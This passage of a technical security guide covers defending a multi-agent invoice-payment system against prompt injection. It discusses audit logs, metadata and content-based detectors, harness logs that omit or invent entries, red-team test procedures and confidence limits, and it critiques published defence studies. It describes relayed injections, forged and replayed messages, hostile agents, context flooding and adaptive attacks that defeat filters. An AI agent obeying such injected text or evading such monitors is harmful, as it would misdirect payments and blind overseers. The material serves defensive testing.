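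With a log of messages alone, an investigator could trace a payment request to a genuine invoice, but not to the database record that supplied the account to be paid. Each payment entry therefore also has to link to that record.

Entry 213 names the clerk and is timestamped 20 seconds after the proposal, too soon for the clerk to have phoned the supplier. The agents and rules worked as the company had designed them to. The human check failed, so retraining Invoice Reader would not have prevented the loss.

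Next, the investigator traces forward from entry 210 by finding every entry that lists it as a parent, then every entry that lists one of those, and so on. This reveals a £6,300 payment that nobody had noticed was missing and a £9,750 payment due on Friday. The company cancels Friday's payment, asks the bank to recall the £54,500 it has already sent, and restores the old account. The investigator should also search the log for the thief's account number, because a second fraudulent email targeting another supplier's file would have no link to the first.

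A parent link shows only that one entry could have influenced another. Suppose Invoice Reader handles forty emails in one conversation and lists all of them as sources of its next report. A forward trace from one bad email would reach almost everything the agent did afterward. Shah and Kathrotia describe the same problem when an agent summarises its history, since one untrusted message can make the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately. The invoice company can avoid most of the problem by starting a new conversation for each email.

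### Alerts from routes, times and volumes

The log's metadata (who contacts whom, when and how much) can also reveal an attack in progress, even without the message text. If an outside agent that normally answers a question with one message starts a long exchange, something may be wrong. Agent session smuggling could have triggered an alert for this pattern.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each run as a graph, with agents and tools as points and their messages and calls as arrows. It looks for unusual behaviour by an agent, suspicious messages, and paths that match known attacks. In one of two case studies, an attacker's email makes an assistant send an unauthorised reply. The email passes from the inbox to a classifier, then to the agent that writes replies and the tool that sends them. Many harmless emails take the same path, so SentinelAgent also uses language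 models to judge the content. He, Wu and colleagues considered treating every unexpected path as an attack but found that this would cause too many false alarms. They report no detection rates.

This is a serious problem for metadata alerts in the invoice system. If five suppliers change banks on a normal day, a sixth request doesn't stand out. The thief's request goes from Invoice Reader to Orchestrator to Supplier Records like the others, and its size and timing are also ordinary because genuine agents send all the messages.

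Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much worse detectors perform without the content of tool calls. Detectors that used only metadata scored 0.64, while one that also analysed the content scored 0.917. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that the detector always ranks an attacked session above a harmless one. The content detector caught only 36.8% of the 57 attacks that changed just a value sent to a tool, such as a file path. Replacing one account number with another is a similar change.

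The test covered calls from agents to tools, not messages between agents. Its metadata included tool names, their order, the length of each response and a digest of the inputs, but not times or senders. Better metadata might therefore help, but it can't distinguish a thief's request from a genuine one with the same route, size and timing.

Zavrak also found that the metadata score rose from 0.64 to 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, because the detector had learned to recognise the tasks. A company buying such a detector should ask how the vendor tested it.

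Statistical alerts compare current traffic with past traffic, so the system needs a record of normal behaviour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that current agent frameworks don't keep one across sessions. An attacker can also change the traffic slowly until the attack looks normal. And because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to find.

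Fixed rules work without an estimate of normal behavior. Invoice Reader has no permission to contact Payments, so even a single attempt is a violation. Code blocks the message, and the blocked attempt is an unusually useful alert because it has few innocent explanations. The company could add a rule that flags any account confirmed less than two minutes after it was proposed, which would have caught the clerk's 20-second approval before the first payment.

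Fixed rules still depend on a good log. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that applied general rules to existing agent records. The rules caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the records didn't include approvals or times. For the invoice company, fixed rules should come first. Statistical alerts can then help find noisy attacks that no rule covers, if an employee has time to investigate the alerts.

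### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain can be intact even when the log it protects is false or incomplete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, the log was written only by the harness, the program that runs a model and carries out its tool calls. They made one harness omit or invent text as it wrote its log, and the hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

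Some logs are incomplete even though no one tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs, though every record looked complete.

Dai and colleagues solved much of this by keeping a second record outside the harness. It showed what passed between the harness and the model, and which programs ran. Comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. Careful reading of the harness's record alone was much less effective. In another set of runs, one model doing this flagged 49% of altered copies and 5% of clean ones.

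The invoice company's bank already lists every transfer, its mail server every email, and its phone system every call. Each day, code can compare these outside records with the log. A transfer that appears only on the bank's list suggests that someone bypassed the enforcement point, while one that appears only in the log may be made up. The enforcement point should also write its log entry before it contacts the bank, and refuse to act if it can't write the entry.

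When agents run programs, the operating system can also record what happens. *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines agents' messages with events such as file changes and network connections. In its example, one agent downloads a document, a second reads the document and then edits a script, and a third runs the script, which sends a secret key to an attacker. The agents' messages alone wouldn't show what the script did. This was a single case study, so it gives no detection rate.

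### False parent links

An agent shouldn't choose its own parent links. A hijacked Invoice Reader could claim that a new account number came from a genuine email, and the investigator would then blame the wrong supplier. Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked may be unable to identify which part of its input led to an answer.

The harness should record everything it gave the model before each message. It should also match each tool result to the call that produced it and ignore any claims about origin in the text itself. In a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, one planted line caused a simple origin check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching results to calls prevented this. PCM's signed records follow the same principle by keeping an agent's own reports separate from what other programs observed.

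The links end at an outside agent, whose harness the company doesn't control. The company should log the agent's replies as a new source, as it does with emails, and the contract should require the provider to keep its own log for a stated period.

### Keeping the log private

A digest hides a long email well, but someone who sees the digest of a short message may be able to recover the message by guessing. If a clerk can answer only "approved" or "rejected", anyone can compute the digest of each answer and check which one matches. A UK bank account number has eight digits, so an ordinary computer can try all 100 million possibilities within minutes.

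A keyed digest prevents this because nobody can compute it without a secret key. If the whole log uses one key, the same account number always gives the same digest, so investigators can search for it, but outsiders can also see when it recurs. Adding a different random value to each entry hides the repetition but makes searching harder. Ghosh uses this method in PCM. The company could use one key for account numbers, which investigators need to find, and random values for everything else.

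Investigators also need the full text. Without it, they could prove that the email in entry 210 hadn't changed but couldn't read the account number in it. The same emails contain names, phone numbers and prices that most employees have no reason to see. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the full text encrypted outside the chain and give each entry its own key, which code derives from a key for the whole batch:

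entry key = KDF(batch key, entry number)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one batch key into a separate key for each log entry, and it can't be run backward to recover the batch key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the other 997. But anyone who obtains the batch key, through theft or a court order, can read the whole batch.

Deriving keys also complicates deletion. Destroying one entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can derive the entry's key again. If the invoice company expects requests to delete personal data, it could give each email an independent random key and destroy that key on request. The email then becomes unreadable in every backup, but its digest stays in the log, so the chain remains intact. Whether this satisfies data protection law depends on the country and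 on what the remaining entries reveal.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping a source's original text for as long as an agent's memory contains anything drawn from it. For a change to a supplier's bank details, that means keeping the supplier's email at least as long as the company uses the account.

Encrypting the text still leaves the metadata readable. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) describes an observer who saw only which agents contacted each other, when, and how much, but predicted the next steps from the start of a workflow and acted before they happened. In the invoice system, a message to the bank-verification agent could reveal that a supplier is changing accounts, which would tell a thief when to send a false correction. The company should therefore restrict access to the whole log and give outsiders only the root.

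## Testing whether the defences work

Before the invoice system pays a real supplier, the company should have a tester attack a copy of it. The tester counts the forbidden actions the copy takes, such as paying an account that no clerk has confirmed, and ignores how suspicious the messages look.

### A test procedure

The builder or an outside reviewer needs a copy of the system with invented suppliers and a test bank that moves no real money. The test has six steps:

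1. **List the forbidden actions.** In the invoice system, these include paying an unconfirmed account, paying an invoice twice, paying more than the purchase order allows and sending supplier records outside the company.
2. **Let every message past the filters.** The results then show what the other defences do when a filter misses an attack.
3. **Run the attacks with the defences off.** An attack that fails against an unprotected system can't show whether a defence works.
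4. **Turn the other defences on and try each of the four ways in.**
5. **Remove one defence at a time and repeat the attacks.**
6. **Run ordinary tasks with everything on, filters included.** Count how many the agents complete, how long they take and how often they need a person.

The fourth step could look like this:

| Way in | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forged message | Sends a request in Orchestrator's name without its key | Code discards it before a model reads it |
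| Altered or replayed message | Changes the account number in a signed request; resends an old request, including after a restart | Code discards both |
| Relayed injection | Emails some invoices with planted instructions and others with only false bank details | No planner reads the instructions, and the new account stays a proposal |
| Hostile member | Replaces one agent's model with a program that sends whatever the tester chooses, using the agent's real credentials | Code blocks everything outside the agent's role |

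The tester should read the results from the test bank and the supplier database, not from the agents' replies, because a reply may not reveal a successful attack. In most scenarios of the Gray Swan competition, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. Code checked what the agent had done in 39 of the 41 scenarios, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Using a language model as the judge is riskier because hostile text can fool it too, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns.

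Running the attacks without defences prevents the common mistake of crediting a defence for attacks that would have failed anyway. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences and found that a standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any defence would have looked nearly perfect on that model. The hostile-member test avoids this problem because it replaces a model with a program that always attempts the forbidden action, however cautious the model was.

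Removing one defence at a time shows which ones matter. If forged messages still fail without signature checks, the tester should find out whether another defence stopped them or the attack never reached the stage where signatures are normally checked. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested a combined defence against users who try to get harmful answers from a model. The combined defence did better than the single defences, but almost all of the advantage came from one layer, which checked the model's output.

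The ordinary tasks matter because a system can prevent all payment fraud by refusing every payment. Ma and colleagues found that DRIFT, which holds an agent to a plan based on the user's request, cut the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. That is a large loss for a model that the standard attack hardly ever fooled.

### How much a result of zero proves

Suppose 50 fraudulent emails all fail. The true attack success rate could still be about 7%, because at that rate all 50 would fail about one time in 40. The Wilson method turns this reasoning into limits for any result. If a share p of n attempts succeeded, the limits are:

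(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% limits, z is 1.96. When no attack succeeds, p is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to:

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 129 | 2.9% |
| 381 | 1.0% |
| 949 | 0.4% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

This table applies to several published results in which no attack succeeded. CaMeL agents resisted the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.9%. Multi-CaMeL stopped all 949 attacks on each model, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.4%.

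The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a margin of zero when no attack succeeds, which wrongly implies that the test proved the system perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) therefore recommends Wilson's method or a Bayesian one for small tests. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) had already recommended Wilson's method for small samples in general.

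Both formulas assume independent attempts. Fifty rewordings of one fraudulent notice mostly test that one notice, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formulas give. The multi-CaMeL test by Peters-Gill and colleagues has the same weakness, since its 949 cases share 35 attack goals. The limits also apply only to the kind of attack and setting tested. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that an attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts when the same model worked through a graphical interface.

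Even a 0.4% attack success rate can be too high if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 33% for 100 emails at 0.4%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so it is best to repeat each attack and measure how often it succeeds. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the average success rate on five harmful tasks rose from 57% to 80% after 25 attempts at each. CAISI also advises reporting each task separately, because an average can obscure a task on which attacks rarely succeed but would be disastrous.

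Small tests also make comparisons difficult. Kurakin and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded in six of 80 scenarios, while a standard attack succeeded in two. The 95% confidence intervals for these success rates overlap (3.5–15.4% and 0.7–8.7%), so a company comparing two defences on a test this size could easily choose the wrong one.

Rules in ordinary code need varied test inputs more than repeated runs. A rule that blocks payments above £50,000 should produce the same result every time, so sending the same request 50 times proves little more than sending it once. More useful tests include payments of exactly £50,000, one penny more, a negative amount and an amount in another currency, as well as two requests sent at the same moment.

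### Why fixed attacks overstate security

Testing a defence against a fixed collection of attacks shows how often old attacks work on average, but an attacker needs only one new attack that works. The defence's designers may also have trained it on the same collection.

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one specially trained model, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. On a smaller set of scenarios, human attackers together succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%, so a company should test its defences with people as well as programs. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a tester can do is try hard to break a defence and fail.

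An attacker can adapt to a defence without inside knowledge. In Ma and colleagues' test, a language model was told only how many attempts had succeeded, then guessed what kind of defence was running and rewrote the attack. After six rounds, the success rate against the filter PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini had risen from 0% to 28.0%. Progent, which uses code to limit tool calls, barely weakened. Attacks on PIGuard succeeded most often, 54.2% of the time, when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on this list", compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. The invoice system falls between these cases because the company chooses the action but the email supplies the amount.

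A tester also has to make sure that new attacks aren't specific to the cases used to develop them. CAISI's testers worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks using some of AgentDojo's tasks, then tried them on the others. The success rate against a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 81%, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. A company can start its collection with attacks that have beaten robust models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that these often work on weaker models too, while attacks that beat weak models rarely work on robust ones.

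Researchers have done much less adaptive testing of defences outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent with a small open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to make it loosen its rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That is encouraging, but the disguise in the adaptive attack may also have made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

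Narisetty and colleagues didn't test an attack that uses only permitted actions, but they name this as the next experiment. It is the most important experiment for the invoice company, so testers should know every rule in the system and try to steal as much as they can without breaking any.

### An example: six agents and fourteen attacks

Few published studies test several defences together in a multi-agent system. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system of six agents that analyses companies' financial filings. An orchestrator directs agents that retrieve documents, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 hostile texts for each, on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role, and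 for each type they reported the highest success rate among the three models.

They added four defences, first separately and then together:

- **Signing:** each message carries a signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it, and receivers set aside unsigned messages.
- **Boundary checks:** code checks the format and length of text entering or leaving an agent, and a classifier looks for instructions.
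- **Tool limits:** each agent can use only the tools for its role.
- **Anomaly detection:** a monitoring agent looks for unusual recipients, volumes, sequences and content.

| Defence | Attacks through user input | Attacks through tool results | Attacks through inter-agent messages | Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the models only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
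| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the total attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with the defences in place. Signing takes 3 milliseconds per message and the boundary checks take 12, which adds 225 milliseconds to a job with 15 messages. The same job takes 4.8 seconds without the defences, so the delay is under 5%.

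### Auditing the result

The effect of signing is hard to explain. In this study, the attacker controls some of the text that agents read but none of the agents. Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but when a genuine agent relays an injection, it signs the message with its own valid signature. The test may have placed hostile text in unsigned messages, in which case the 2.8% measures protection against forgery. The record of contributors could also have helped if receivers had rejected text from outside, but the paper mentions rejecting only unsigned messages.

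The 2.8% also conflicts with the paper's list of attacks that signing stops. The list includes three of the four attacks through messages but omits context flooding, in which an agent's long replies push the receiver's instructions out of the text it can process. Context flooding succeeded in 14 of 50 attempts (28%). Even if signing stopped every attempt at the other three, the average for the category would be 28% ÷ 4 = 7%. To reach 2.8%, flooding would have had to succeed at most six times, and the paper doesn't explain why signing would reduce it.

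The total has a problem too. Weighted by the number of attack types, the four combined figures average:

(3 × 3.8% + 4 × 4.6% + 4 × 1.2% + 3 × 3.4%) / 14 = 3.2%

The paper reports 4.2%. The same calculation reproduces the starting figure of 31.2%, so the averaging method is probably not the cause of the discrepancy. The combined figures also don't match whole numbers of attacks. With 50 texts for each of three types, five successes would be 3.3% and six would be 4.0%, but the table has 3.8%. Pooling the results from all three models would explain only two of the four figures. These may be reporting errors, but a reader can't tell which number is right without the raw results.

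Two of the four defences depend partly on inspecting content, although Paul and Nandy describe them all as architectural. The boundary checks use a classifier, and the anomaly detector considers "atypical content patterns". The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless text. If a job involved 15 messages and the errors were independent, about 29% of harmless jobs would have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy didn't report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed, so the defences could disrupt ordinary work much more than the 225-millisecond delay alone would.

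It is also unclear how the anomaly detector stopped any attacks. It can read messages but not change them, and the agents don't wait for it. Some other part of the system would have to act on its alerts in time, and the paper doesn't describe one. If the test counted an alert as a failed attack, the 4.5% figure measures detection rather than prevention.

Finally, when a hostile text failed at first, the researchers revised it to get past the agents' built-in instructions, but they didn't revise it again after adding the defences. Comparing the starting rate with the final rate therefore exaggerates the improvement, because only the starting rate reflects attacks adapted to the system being tested. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better.

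Each of the 14 attacks in the study worked at least 16% of the time on some 2024 model, so telling agents to refuse improper requests was not enough for those models. Tool limits kept agents away from tools outside their roles, as designed, but 34% of attacks through tool results still succeeded, presumably by misusing permitted tools or corrupting an answer. No single defence did well in every category, so there is good reason to combine several. But a builder shouldn't expect a rate of 4.2%, or rely on signing to stop relayed injections.

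### What each defence covers

The table below shows what each defence does by itself, assuming it works as designed and the keys are safe. "Only records" means the defence helps identify the source of an attack but does not prevent it.

| Way in | Text filter | Signatures with replay checks | Separate channels with provenance tags | Rules and approvals | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged message | Limits | Stops | No effect | Limits | Only records |
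| Altered or replayed message | No effect | Stops | No effect | Limits | Only records |
| Relayed injection: planted instruction | Limits | Only records | Stops | Limits | Only records |
| Relayed injection: false data | Limits | Only records | Only records | Limits | Only records |
| Hostile member | Limits | Only records | Limits | Limits | Only records |

Nothing in the table completely stops false data or a hostile member. The company depends on limits to protect against these, especially the clerk's phone call. Separate channels give some protection from a hijacked Invoice Reader, because other agents treat its replies only as data, but none from a hijacked Orchestrator. A filter won't detect an altered account number because the new digits look as ordinary as the old ones.

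### When the system is ready

The company should set its criteria before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. For the invoice system, they might be:

| What the tester checks | The system is ready if |
|---|---|
| Rules in code | No forbidden action happens, even at the exact limits. One failure is a bug, however many other tests succeeded. |
| Attacks on the whole system | None succeeds in 381 varied attempts for each way in, which puts the upper limit at about 1%. |
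| Attackers who know the defences | They cause no forbidden action in two weeks of trying. |
| Theft by permitted actions | The largest theft that testers can find is one the company could afford. |
| One defence removed | Money never reaches an unconfirmed account when filters, signatures or separate channels are missing. |
| Ordinary work | At least 95% of genuine invoices go through without help, the rest reach an employee before they are due, and the clerk has time to phone about every change of account. |
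| Audit log | Someone who didn't run the attacks can trace each one to its source. |

The row on removing defences leaves out the enforcement point because money can reach the thief without it. For the same reason, the enforcement point needs the most thorough testing. The numbers can be adjusted, since a small company may not be able to afford 381 varied attempts for each way in. With 100 attempts, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 3.7%, and the company could compensate by lowering its payment limit.

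A pass applies only to the system as tested, so the company should repeat the tests when it changes a model, tool or rule, or connects an outside agent. Each round should include every attack that has worked before, plus new ones, because a fix may block only the exact attack that exposed the problem. The company can also start with a limit of £5,000 per payment and raise it once the bank's records have matched the log for a few months.
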